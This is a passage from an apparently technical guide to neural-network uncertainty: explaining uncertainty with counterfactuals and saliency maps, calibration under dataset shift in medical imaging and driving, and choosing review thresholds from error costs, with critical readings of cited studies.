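The last part is the total change across all features, and λ sets how much that change counts. Suppose one candidate lowers the entropy to 0.05 bits with a total change of 10, and another lowers it to 0.3 bits with a change of 2. If λ is 0.02, the sums are 0.25 and 0.34, so the first candidate is chosen because its sum is lower. If λ is 0.1, the sums are 1.05 and 0.5, so the second is chosen. The display then highlights the difference between the original and the result.

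The generative model keeps the changes plausible. Without it, the program could lower the uncertainty by adding scattered noise to the pixels, and a person could not tell from that noise what had made the model uncertain.

To test CLUE, Antorán and colleagues needed data whose true uncertainty they knew. They trained a generative model on real data, treated it as the ground truth, and trained a new network on artificial cases drawn from it. They could then check whether CLUE's changes reduced the true uncertainty or only the network's estimate of it. Their score combined the uncertainty removed with the size of the change, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. For aleatoric uncertainty on handwritten digits, CLUE scored 0.27. A method that replaces selected features scored 0.50, and one that takes a single step in the direction that lowers uncertainty fastest scored 0.68. On several tabular datasets,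 however, replacing selected features did better than CLUE. In a small user study, CLUE's examples helped machine-learning students predict when a network would be uncertain.

The quality of the explanation depends on the quality of the generative model. Antorán and colleagues found that a weak generative model failed to reproduce some details of the digits, so CLUE highlighted those details even though they had not made the network uncertain. In a hospital, this could happen with a rare but harmless feature that the generative model has never learned to reproduce.

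CLUE also shows only one counterfactual per search, which can be one-sided. For example, a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 becomes clear if the program redraws it as either. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extends CLUE to produce a varied set of counterfactuals. It also offers a faster version that summarises the changes for developers auditing a network.

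In Iversen and colleagues' planted-noise test, CLUE found 6–7% of the noise features in individual cases, no better than guessing. The test may have been unusually hard for CLUE because the 75 features were independent random numbers. A generative model could hardly compress them without losing information, and rebuilding a case would change many features at once. On the red wine data with five added noise features, CLUE found 59–67% of them, compared with 80–92% for Shapley values applied to the variance.

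### Missing and conflicting evidence

Neither method shows whether the network found too little evidence or evidence for several answers. Jeong and colleagues designed the Uncertainty Activation Map to separate these cases. It starts from an evidential network, which gives each class a belief and puts the unsupported remainder into vacuity. The program then makes a saliency map for every class. Let bₖ be the belief in class k and Gₖ the value of its saliency map at a pixel, scaled from 0 to 1. The vacuity at that pixel is

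1 − Σₖ bₖGₖ.

Dissonance, or conflicting evidence, is high where two classes with a belief above 0.1 both depend on the same pixel. For classes i and j it is

[1 − |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| / (Gᵢ + Gⱼ)] × (Gᵢ + Gⱼ)/2 × (bᵢ + bⱼ)/2.

With more than two such classes, the program averages over all pairs.

One of their examples is a photograph of a cat for which the network had a belief of 0.35 in "cat", 0.37 in "dog" and a vacuity of 0.28. The dissonance map was brightest on the face and upper body, where cats and dogs look alike. Here is how the formulas would work for three pixels with invented saliency values:

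| Pixel | Saliency for "cat" | Saliency for "dog" | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Body | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The background gets the highest possible vacuity, and would even if the network were 95% sure of "cat". When nearly all the belief is in one class, the vacuity map is that class's saliency map with the colours reversed. A doctor who assumed that the bright areas caused the uncertainty would often be looking at irrelevant background.

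The dissonance map has a different limitation in that it can miss conflict between separate parts of an image. If a Pap smear image contains a normal cell next to an abnormal one, each cell may support a different answer. The saliency maps for the two answers then barely overlap, so the formula gives little dissonance at any pixel, although the network as a whole has conflicting evidence.

Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the method spreads beliefs about the whole image over its pixels and does not measure the evidence in each region. They suggest dividing the image into 50 to 100 regions and running the network on each one separately. This would be slower, but the results would be closer to what a checker wants to know.

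The main test deleted pixels in order of their score on the map. On average over five datasets, the network's vacuity rose more when deletion started with the low-vacuity pixels than with the high-vacuity ones. But the network relies on the low-vacuity pixels, so deleting them should make its output less certain. To show that the high-vacuity pixels cause the uncertainty, the test would have to find that deleting them lowers the network's vacuity. The test also used correctly classified images with the highest beliefs, which are not the images a person would need to check.

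The evidence from medical images is limited. Only 33 of the brain scans in the Alzheimer's dataset had any dissonance to test. On these scans, the order of deletion made almost no difference with FullGrad, the saliency method the researchers recommend, but a clear difference with another method. The scan they illustrate has beliefs of 0.49 and 0.36 and a vacuity of 0.37. These should add up to 1 but add up to 1.22, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

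### How stable is the explanation?

Saliency maps can be uncertain, because a network trained again from different random weights may rely on different pixels. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) combines the saliency maps from each network in an ensemble, or from each dropout run, pixel by pixel. The "intersection" map takes the 5th percentile of the values, so a pixel stands out only if about 95% of the maps highlight it. The "union" map takes the 95th percentile, so a pixel stands out even if only a few maps highlight it.

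They tested this on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, where only the digit should matter. With an ensemble of 100 networks, these were the results:

| Map | Share of positive saliency that fell on the digit | AUROC for digit pixels against background |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 99.99% | 0.16 |
| Average | 94% | 0.50 |
| Union | 77% | 0.88 |

The intersection map highlighted nearly nothing outside the digit, but it left out most of the digit. The union map covered more of both the digit and the background. On lung tissue, a map close to the union (the 99th percentile) located cancer cells somewhat better than an ordinary saliency map (AUROC 0.72 versus 0.65). Bykov and colleagues suggest using such maps for screening, where missing a few tumour cells is the greater danger.

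An intersection map can also reveal that a network relies on an irrelevant feature. In a collection of photographs where many pictures of horses carried a watermark, the map for "horse" highlighted the watermark, so the network's reliance on it was systematic rather than an accident of one saliency map.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, divide the standard deviation of the saliency maps at each pixel by their average. A high ratio means that the pixel's importance varies widely between networks. Guided backpropagation gave steadier saliency maps than integrated gradients. Steadiness is weak evidence of quality, though, since a method that highlighted every edge in the image regardless of the network would be perfectly steady.

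Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro distinguish uncertainty about an explanation from an explanation of uncertainty. For example, five networks may all give a cell a 50% chance of being abnormal and mark the same pixels as important. The explanation is then stable even though the prediction is as uncertain as it can be.

Under certain conditions, however, the two are connected. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, use a method by Bley and colleagues that relies on this connection. Suppose the attributions for each network add up to its prediction:

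| | Age | Blood marker | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | +4 | +6 | 10 |
| Network 2 | +4 | −2 | 2 |
| Variance | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Only the blood marker makes the networks' predictions differ, so the variance of its attribution explains the variance of the prediction. But if the attributions were +5 and −5 for one network and −5 and +5 for the other, both predictions would be 0, even though each feature's attribution would have a variance of 25. To rule out such cancellation, the engineer also has to check how the attributions vary together (their covariance), which a map with one value per feature doesn't show.

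The method counts variation between explanations as uncertainty, so it also needs an attribution technique that adds no randomness of its own. When Schiller and colleagues repeated it on a wine dataset with a version of Shapley values that uses random sampling, the feature rankings from different runs had a correlation of about 0.01. With three techniques that don't use random sampling, the correlation was above 0.95. Iversen and colleagues had good results with Shapley values, but they explained one variance output directly rather than measuring variation between explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, says that there is still no principled framework for carrying a model's uncertainty over to its explanations.

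### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation of uncertainty is faithful if it identifies what actually raises the network's estimate, and plausible if it matches what a person would expect. The example of the cat that resembles a dog shows only plausibility. So does Iversen and colleagues' example of a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, where the explanations highlighted the eyes, mouth and forehead, especially on faces distorted by emotion. It is reasonable to be unsure about these areas, but something else might have raised the network's uncertainty. Comparing a map with areas that human annotators find difficult also tests only plausibility.

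Planted noise gives stronger evidence because the engineer knows the cause. Schiller and colleagues still class such tests as checks against prior beliefs, since the network may not respond to the planted feature as expected. On the wine data, they moved one feature at a time far outside its usual range. The feature usually rose in the ranking with the three techniques that don't use random sampling. When they inverted the colours of small patches in handwritten digits, the patches fell in the ranking with every technique. The explanations may have been wrong, or the inverted patches may not have been what made the network unsure.

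Deletion tests measure faithfulness more directly, because they change the input and record what the network does. But an image with parts removed may be unlike anything in the training data, so deleting the true source of doubt can raise the uncertainty instead of lowering it. Schiller and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked features with typical values in the wine table and blurred them in the digit images, then compared different techniques' test scores case by case. The scores had a correlation of 0.82 on the wine data but only 0.04 on the digits, where they varied so much between cases that the researchers doubt the test can be trusted. They tested only these two datasets, with 100 cases in each of five rounds.

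A hospital can avoid much of this problem by starting with clear scans. The engineer blurs one region of a held-out scan and checks that the uncertainty estimate rises. She then restores the region that the explanation marks as the source. If the estimate falls back, the explanation marked the correct region, and restoring it added only real image data. This test covers only the kinds of damage that the engineer thought of, but it is quick enough to repeat on hundreds of scans.

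### People and networks are unsure about different images

A person who sees a bright patch on an uncertainty map naturally asks what is hard to see there, which assumes that networks and people find the same things difficult. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025) tests that assumption on three collections of photographs of everyday objects, which several people had labelled. It compares the entropy of the human labels for each photograph with the network's predictive entropy.

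| Collection | Highest correlation, usual training | Correlation after training on human label frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-N | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet-16H | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The left-hand figures are the best results from six ways of estimating uncertainty. Mendes and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they conclude that there is no clear correlation between human and network uncertainty, because the correlations for CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H were weak but statistically significant. Two of the collections had only about four to six labels per photograph, which makes the human entropy a rough measure and probably lowers the correlation.

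The study measured uncertainty for whole photographs, so it doesn't show how well people would read an uncertainty map. But it suggests that how clear or blurred a region looks may not match how difficult it is for the network. An oncologist who dismisses a bright patch on the map because the scan looks sharp there may miss a real warning.

This mismatch can help when a person and a model work together, though, because an oncologist can quickly judge the scans that are difficult only for the network.

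### Using explanations to catch confident errors

These methods can't trace uncertainty that the network doesn't report, so they don't help with silent failures. In *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to catch these failures by comparing saliency maps. Their networks inspect photographs of electrical parts for surface defects, and the dangerous error is to pass a defective part.

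When the network outputs "no defect", the program makes three maps. One highlights the evidence for "defect", one highlights the evidence for "no defect", and a general map shows whatever stands out inside the network regardless of the output. The program measures how much the general map overlaps with each of the other two, as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If the overlap with the "defect" map exceeds the overlap with the "no defect" map by more than 0.2, a person should check the part. The idea is that a real defect still stands out inside the network even when the final output is wrong.

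The larger test had 894 good parts and 110 defective ones. The network passed 19 of the defective parts:

| Check | Missed defects caught | Good parts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 95% | 2 of 19 | 13 of 887 |
| Comparing maps | 10 of 19 | 64 of 887 |
| Comparing maps after altering the image | 17 of 19 | 468 of 887 |

The bottom row comes from a variant that first changes each image slightly towards the answer "defect", to make faint defects stand out. With a different network, this variant caught all 14 missed defects but also flagged 631 of the 881 good parts that the network had passed. A person would then have to inspect most of the parts.

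Dong and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor guide to these errors, but their test doesn't establish this. Comparing maps flagged 74 parts, 10 of them defective (14%), while the confidence check flagged 15, 2 of them defective (13%). A higher confidence threshold would have flagged more parts and might have caught as many defects. A fair test would have both methods flag the same number of parts and include an ensemble.

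Even after the map comparison, 9 of the 832 parts that passed without review were defective, or about 1 in 92. A factory that can tolerate only 1 defect in 10,000 could not rely on this check alone.

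## Testing the estimate under changed conditions

An uncertainty estimate that flags most errors on familiar images may stop doing so when a hospital buys a new scanner or a car drives into fog. Accuracy usually falls after such a change, so an engineer needs to know whether uncertainty rises too, and whether it rises on the cases the network gets wrong.

The easiest test is graded corruption, in which the engineer adds blur, noise or uneven brightness to held-out images in steps, from barely visible to severe. The right answers stay the same, so she needs no new labels. A more realistic test uses labelled cases from another hospital, scanner or city, which may differ in ways that nobody thought to simulate. She should also try inputs that belong to none of the network's classes, such as a speck of dust on a Pap smear.

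She keeps the network and its temperature fixed, because they will be fixed when conditions change in use. At each step she records the accuracy, average confidence, ECE and AUROC for errors. Every answer is wrong for unfamiliar classes, so there she measures how often an unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the best-known test of this kind. They trained networks on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet. Then they distorted the test photographs in 16 ways at five intensities, which made 80 distorted versions of each test set. These are the ECEs over the 80 versions:

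| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Softmax with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method became less reliable as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly distorted photographs, but a temperature that suits clean photographs is too low once accuracy has dropped. The ensemble remained the most reliable, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten.

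Ensembles did not perform best on every task. When testing predictions of clicks on advertisements, the researchers simulated change by randomly replacing some of the input categories. The ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, about the same as the single network's 0.097, while dropout's was 0.085. Temperature scaling gave a worse ECE and a worse Brier score than no correction.

### Newer networks start from underconfidence

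Hekler and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with newer networks and found the opposite trend. The ECE of ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA fell as the distortion increased, while that of the older networks rose. On a set of newly collected photographs, the newer networks' ECE also fell, by 0.022 to 0.037, and the older networks' rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

This sounds like progress, but a falling ECE doesn't show that the estimate responds to the change. The newer networks start out underconfident, so a drop in accuracy can bring it closer to their confidence. Imagine a network that gives every answer 80% confidence, however blurred the image is. An engineer corrects it on clean images, which raises its confidence to 90%:

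| Images | Accuracy | ECE at 80% confidence | ECE at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mild blur | 80% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Heavy blur | 60% | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Under mild blur the uncorrected network is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence has not changed. To see this, an engineer needs to record the average confidence as well as the ECE. The table also shows that temperature scaling worsened EVA's calibration at the two highest levels of distortion, raising its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034.

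The newer networks' advantage did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues trained them further on skin photographs and distorted the test images in 15 ways. ECE then rose along with the error rate in every network, much as in 2019. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the good ImageNet results came from training on vast numbers of similar photographs, not from the networks' design.

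General-purpose models can have the same problem with the confidence they state in words. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an example in which researchers asked the model Claude where a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto was taken. As they blurred the photograph further, the answer changed from the right bridge to "Kyoto, Japan" and then to Lake Como in Italy. The stated confidence stayed between 60% and 90% and did not indicate which answers were right.

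### A new hospital

Moving to another hospital can change the patients, the disease rate and the way doctors label scans, while blurring an image changes none of these. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* trained two networks, DenseNet and ResNet, on one collection of chest X-rays and tested them on another. The AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.94 to 0.81 for DenseNet and from 0.91 to 0.84 for ResNet.

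DenseNet therefore looked better on familiar X-rays and worse on new ones. The paper presents this reversal as a main result, but the familiar test set had only 202 X-rays, and the two networks' margins of error overlap in both settings. The saliency maps are more informative. In 15 of DenseNet's 18 confident correct detections, the map highlighted the upper right lung, and the maps for its 8 confident false alarms looked the same. The network may have learned where collapsed lungs tended to appear in its training set instead of what they look like.

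The paper's temperatures, fitted on familiar X-rays, were all between 0.75 and 0.82, so they were bound to raise confidence on wrong answers as well as right ones. Calibration on the new X-rays hardly improved. For fluid around the lungs, for example, ResNet's ECE stayed at 0.18.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, looked for better remedies. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks and tested them on real changes, including new mammography scanners and different stains for tissue slides. The best correction for a single network was to calibrate it on task images mixed with about a tenth as many photographs of unrelated textures. No answer to such a photograph is right, so the textures probably raise the temperature and lower confidence on all images. That would also explain why calibration on familiar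 images often became worse.

Starting from a foundation model and averaging three networks each improved calibration, both on familiar images and after a shift, whichever correction the researchers used. The texture photographs often made calibration worse for these ensembles. After a shift, calibrating each network before averaging worked better than calibrating the average. Calibrating the networks first can change the ensemble's answers, so the engineer has to check its accuracy again.

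A hospital can't safely choose a calibration method by its results on familiar data, so it needs some labelled cases from the place where it will use the network. Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked seven calibration methods by expected calibration error (ECE) for each of eight vision-language models, once on familiar data and once on data from elsewhere. On eye photographs, the two rankings were unrelated or inversely related for most of the models.

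### Fog, rain and night driving

A driving network has to find objects as well as name them. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime street scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They measured detection with a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. Fog cost the detectors at most 3% of their clear-weather score, even though the foggy scenes came from a different collection. Night cost them 50 to 63%. These are the results for three of the five:

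| Detector | Score, clear | Score, night | ECE, clear | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

YOLO11m lost more than half of its score at night, yet its ECE improved. Mahin and colleagues read the low ECE as a sign of reliable confidence, which is true only of the boxes that the detector draws. A missed pedestrian has no box and no confidence, so the miss can't affect the ECE, and any test of a detector has to count missed objects separately. YOLO11m found 55% of the people in the scenes in clear weather and 36% at night. The boxes it did draw around people were right about as often, 74% of the time at night compared with 75% in clear weather. A display of this detector's confidence would therefore look as trustworthy at night as by day, even though nearly two thirds of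 the people had no box at night.

Corrections for driving networks also help much less when conditions change. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested networks that locate objects in three dimensions. On corrupted input, the usual corrections changed calibration little. Versions that accounted for each input's similarity to familiar data did better, both on corrupted input and when a network trained in Boston was tested on street scenes from Singapore. Roschewitz and colleagues found that a related method helped on mammograms but sometimes did harm on tissue slides.

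One method can also rank its predictions by reliability better than another but be less well calibrated. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compared ensembles with mixtures of experts, which combine several specialised subnetworks in one model. On corrupted images of street scenes, the mixtures' uncertainty estimates were better at separating correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones, but the ensembles were often better calibrated.

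### Does uncertainty rise with the errors?

*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (Shet, Liang and Zhang, 2026) compares a single network with an ensemble of three at outlining brain tumours on degraded MRI scans from 271 patients. Under the most severe uneven brightness, the single network's Dice fell from 0.900 to 0.882 and its ECE rose by about 25%, but its average uncertainty rose by only about 5%. Disagreement among the ensemble's three networks rose by 23% under the same condition and by 31% under the most severe blur.

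Disagreement did respond more strongly, but these percentages exaggerate the difference because Shet and colleagues measured disagreement as a variance, which is a squared quantity. The standard deviation, which is on the same scale as a probability, rises by about 11% and 14%. These figures are also averages over all patients, so if disagreement normally varies a lot from one patient to the next, a rise of this size may not make a degraded scan stand out.

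The ranking of errors within each scan worsened slightly as the scans deteriorated, with the AUROC falling from about 0.87 to 0.86. Disagreement may therefore be more useful for warning that something is wrong with a scan than for showing where the outline is wrong.

A larger drop in quality does more damage. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), noise and blur had these effects on an outlining network:

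| Corruption | Dice | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 |

The paper reports that Dice fell by 75% and the AUROC by only 14%. But random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the estimate's advantage over guessing fell by about 40%, from 0.265 to 0.155. Mild corruption was enough to cause this drop. Under strong corruption, the ranking was of little practical use anyway, because most pixels were wrong and a reviewer would have had to redraw the outline.

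The paper recommends that teams keep monitoring the average uncertainty and the AUROC on a small labelled set after the network goes into use. For whole-image diagnoses, that set shouldn't be too small, because 100 cases at 95% accuracy would include only five errors for calculating the AUROC.

An uncertainty estimate can rise as accuracy falls and still fail to flag many errors. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) tested its networks on ultrasound images from a second collection. Accuracy dropped significantly, and it was lower where uncertainty was higher. Yet uncertainty was low on average and for most pixels.

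### Why confidence can be highest far from the training data

A network learns a decision boundary between inputs that get different answers. The network's confidence depends on an input's distance from this boundary, not its distance from the training data.

Suppose a network classifies cells by the width of the nucleus alone. The normal cells in the training set have nuclei about 8 micrometres wide, and the abnormal ones about 14. The network puts the boundary halfway, at 11, and the score for "abnormal" exceeds the score for "normal" by

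width − 11.

The network assigns a confidence of 50% to a nucleus of 11 micrometres and 95% to one of 14. It labels a speck of dust 40 micrometres wide "abnormal" with more than 99.99% confidence, because the speck is further from the decision boundary than any cell in the training set. Training did not penalise this confidence because the training set contained nothing of that size.

Real networks have curved boundaries, but the most common type builds its curves from straight pieces. The outermost pieces stay straight forever, so the gap between the scores usually keeps growing as an input moves away from the data. The 2018 proof that confidence can grow arbitrarily high relies on these straight outer pieces.

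An ensemble helps with some unfamiliar inputs. If five networks also use the darkness of the nucleus, each network's boundary becomes a line on a chart of width against darkness. The lines nearly coincide among the training cells, where the data constrains them, and spread apart further away. The networks disagree about an object that falls between the lines, so the ensemble's uncertainty is high. But the speck of dust may lie far to one side of all five lines, in which case the networks all confidently label it "abnormal".

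Tests show that networks can also be confident about inputs from classes they were not trained on. When Ovadia and colleagues gave letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, the networks answered with high confidence under most of the methods tested. They also trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA and added sequences from 60 other classes to the test. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were right. Valdenegro-Toro gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on digits. Entropy was very low for some of the clothes and high for some of the digits, so no entropy threshold could completely separate clothes from digits.

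### Deliberately altered inputs

Someone may also change an input on purpose. Small alterations can distort a network's confidence without changing the predicted label, so a user who looks only at the label would not notice. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) warns that falsely high uncertainty could overload a hospital's reviewers with cases that need no review, and falsely low uncertainty could let doubtful cases through unreviewed.

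The best-studied defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add altered examples with their correct labels to the training set. It was designed to protect the predicted label. Ledda and colleagues argue that it also protects the uncertainty estimate, because it limits how much an alteration can change that estimate. They base this on theory and on tests of publicly available networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and see no need for a separate defence in common situations.

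By their analysis, the adversarial training that provides this protection also makes a network less confident than the true probabilities justify, so a hospital would have to recalibrate it or accept more referrals. Adversarial training also often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Nearly all the research concerns the entropy of a single network, so it provides little evidence on whether disagreement within an ensemble is equally safe. A hospital can also protect every kind of estimate by limiting who can change an image between the scanner and the network.

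### What makes the model itself more robust

An uncertainty display leaves a fixed network's errors unchanged, but averaging several networks can remove some of them. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests on distorted photographs, ensembles were the most accurate and best-calibrated method. The researchers checked whether size alone explained this by doubling the width of single networks, which brought no gain under medium or strong distortion. That supports averaging as the cause, although a network of double width still has fewer weights than ten ordinary ones. The benefit is smaller for outlines. Averaging three networks raised Shet and colleagues' Dice score on undistorted scans by 0.003 to 0.007, and averaging five raised it by about 0.02 in *IMPACT-Seg*.

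Because these gains don't depend on the map, comparing a single network without a map to an ensemble with one mixes the effect of averaging with any effect of the map. Adding an ensemble without a map separates the two. The difference between the single network and this ensemble is due to averaging, and any difference between the two ensembles is due to the map.

An uncertainty estimate can still make the model more robust indirectly, by helping engineers choose new training data. Suppose a network makes 100 errors in 1,000 scans from a new scanner, and the estimate flags 200 scans that contain 70 of the errors. Experts correct the outlines in the flagged scans, and the engineers retrain the network on them. The retrained network may then make fewer errors of those kinds. The other 30 errors are silent failures and are missing from the new training data, so the experts should also check some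 unflagged scans. A random 100 of the 800 unflagged scans would contain about four of these errors.

People have to make the corrections because, as Shet and colleagues note, labels produced by a network carry its errors into the training, with unknown effects on calibration. The flagged scans are also a poor choice for recalibration because the network got only 130 of the 200 right (65%), compared with 90% of all the scans. A temperature fitted on the flagged scans would make the network underconfident on other scans.

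How well an estimate finds errors doesn't show how much retraining on the cases it flags would help. Shet and colleagues and Mahin and colleagues did not retrain their networks on flagged cases, so their results don't show whether this would fix outlines on degraded scans or detection at night. Hofman and colleagues compared different kinds of uncertainty with each other as ways to choose which images to label next, so their test doesn't show how far a hospital's own error rate would fall.

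To check whether the uncertainty estimate helps choose better training scans, the engineers can retrain one copy of the network on the 200 flagged scans and another on 200 scans chosen at random, then compare both with the original on new scans. If both copies improve on the original by the same amount, the gain came from the extra labels and not from using the uncertainty estimate to choose the scans. The engineers need to repeat the corruption tests on whichever copy they keep, because retraining changes the network's uncertainty estimates as well as its answers.

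## Deciding when a person must review or take over

Once engineers know how well an uncertainty estimate detects errors, they have to decide which cases the network may handle alone. In selective prediction, the network's answer stands if its uncertainty is below a threshold; otherwise, the case goes to a person. Coverage is the share of cases in which the answer stands. The error rate among these cases matters most for safety, because no person checks them.

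Suppose a calibrated network classifies 1,000 cells and gets 70 wrong. This is how the results change as the engineer raises the confidence required for an answer to stand:

| Confidence required | Coverage | Unreviewed errors | Error rate among answered cases | Total cost if an error costs 10 reviews | Total cost if an error costs 50 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70 | 7.0% | 700 | 3,500 |
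| 80% | 90% | 40 | 4.4% | 500 | 2,100 |
| 90% | 80% | 25 | 3.1% | 450 | 1,450 |
| 95% | 60% | 11 | 1.8% | 510 | 950 |
| 98% | 40% | 4 | 1.0% | 640 | 800 |

Some papers define the error rate differently. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues divide the unreviewed errors by all cases, which would give 2.5% instead of 3.1% at a threshold of 90%. This rate would be zero if the network referred every case, so they also report the share of all cases that the network answers correctly without referral, which is 77.5% in this example.

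### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The last two columns give a weighted total of reviews and unreviewed errors, with each review counting as 1. Among the thresholds in the table, 90% gives the lowest total if an error counts as much as 10 reviews, and 98% does if it counts as much as 50.

A short formula gives the same thresholds. Let p be the calibrated confidence, C the cost of a missed error and R the cost of a review, which is the same whether the review finds an error or turns out to be needless. Letting the answer stand costs (1 − p) × C on average, so a review is worthwhile when

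(1 − p) × C > R, or p < 1 − R/C.

This assumes that the reviewer corrects every error in the cases she reviews. If she catches only 80% of them, each review prevents fewer errors on average, and the threshold for an error that costs as much as 10 reviews falls from 90% to 87.5%. The formula also requires calibrated confidence. If the estimate ranks cases well but isn't calibrated, the engineer can instead add up the costs at each threshold on held-out cases, as in the table. Staff time may also limit the threshold. If reviewers can see only 100 of the 1,000 cells, the threshold can't go above 80%, and the laboratory has to accept 40 unreviewed errors or find more staff.

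Some wrong answers can do more harm than others. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, still in development, that finds print defects on electric shavers. Suppose a review costs €1, rejecting a good shaver costs €10 and accepting a defective one costs €100. If q is the probability of a defect, accepting the shaver costs €100q on average and rejecting it costs €10(1 − q). Accepting is cheapest when q is below 1%, rejecting is cheapest when it is above 90%, and a person should inspect everything in between.

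Their design can also let a defect through without any uncertainty estimate. An initial program accepts the shavers that look normal and passes only the others to the classifier that estimates uncertainty. The researchers have not yet tested the whole system. They tested the classifier on 24 real images of three kinds of defect, and its ECE was about 0.2 or higher with the largest training set. So few images can't measure calibration well, but these results don't justify relying on a cutoff of 1%.

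Verifying that a system meets a strict limit requires a very large test. If a factory allows 1 defect in 10,000 parts, it would have to check about 30,000 automatically accepted parts and find no defects to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit.

### A threshold for spinal tuberculosis scans

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, tested a review threshold on real scans. Spinal tuberculosis causes lesions with blurred edges on MRI, and surgeons use outlines of these lesions to plan operations. The researchers trained a network on 160 patients from one hospital and tested it on 50 from two others. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, averaged the entropy over each patient's images and rescaled it from 0 to 1. They counted an outline as bad if its Dice score was below 0.80.

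They chose the threshold using only the first hospital's patients. In five rounds, they trained the network on four fifths of these patients and used the rest to find the threshold with the highest value of

sensitivity + specificity − 1.

The median of the five thresholds was 0.52. The researchers applied it unchanged to the 50 new patients, which makes this a fair test. It flagged 84.3% of the bad outlines (sensitivity) and let through 79.6% of the good ones (specificity), so about one bad outline in six would pass without review.

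With only 50 patients, these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 62.4% to 94.5%, so the threshold might miss between 1 in 18 and 3 in 8 bad outlines. The interval for specificity is 63.7% to 90.8%. The 84.3% is also puzzling, because no whole number of cases out of 50 or fewer gives that percentage. Before the study began, the researchers excluded 34 patients with severe metal artefacts on their scans and 18 with very small lesions, who may be among those for whom a warning matters most.

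Of the outlines that the threshold flagged, 71.2% were bad. This share, the positive predictive value, depends on how common bad outlines are. The reported figures imply that about 37% of the outlines in the test were bad. At a hospital where only 5% are bad, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a very different result in 1,000 scans:

| | 37% bad outlines | 5% bad outlines |
|---|---|---|
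| Bad outlines flagged | 312 | 42 |
| Bad outlines that pass | 58 | 8 |
| Good outlines flagged | 129 | 194 |
| Share of flagged outlines that are bad | 71% | 18% |
| Share of passed outlines that are bad | 10% | 1% |

At the second hospital, more than four out of five flags would be false alarms, and reviewers might start to dismiss them. The real figures could differ, because a hospital with fewer bad outlines probably has easier scans, and the network's uncertainty on those may be lower. Duan and colleagues warn against using the 0.52 threshold with another scanner or network without recalibrating it.

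They propose that outlines below the threshold go straight to automatic measurement and surgical planning, while a senior doctor checks the rest. In their test, this would let about 56% of the outlines pass, and about 1 in 10 of those would be bad. That seems too many for planning an operation, although they present the other nine as a reason for confidence.

Their way of choosing the threshold also contains a hidden assumption about costs. It gives the same weight to missing 1% of the bad outlines as to flagging 1% of the good ones. With 370 bad and 630 good outlines, 3.7 missed outlines would count the same as 6.3 needless reviews, which makes a missed outline only 1.7 times as costly as a needless review. If it is really ten times as costly, a lower threshold is better. These are the results per 1,000 scans, based on the sensitivity and specificity that the study reports for other thresholds:

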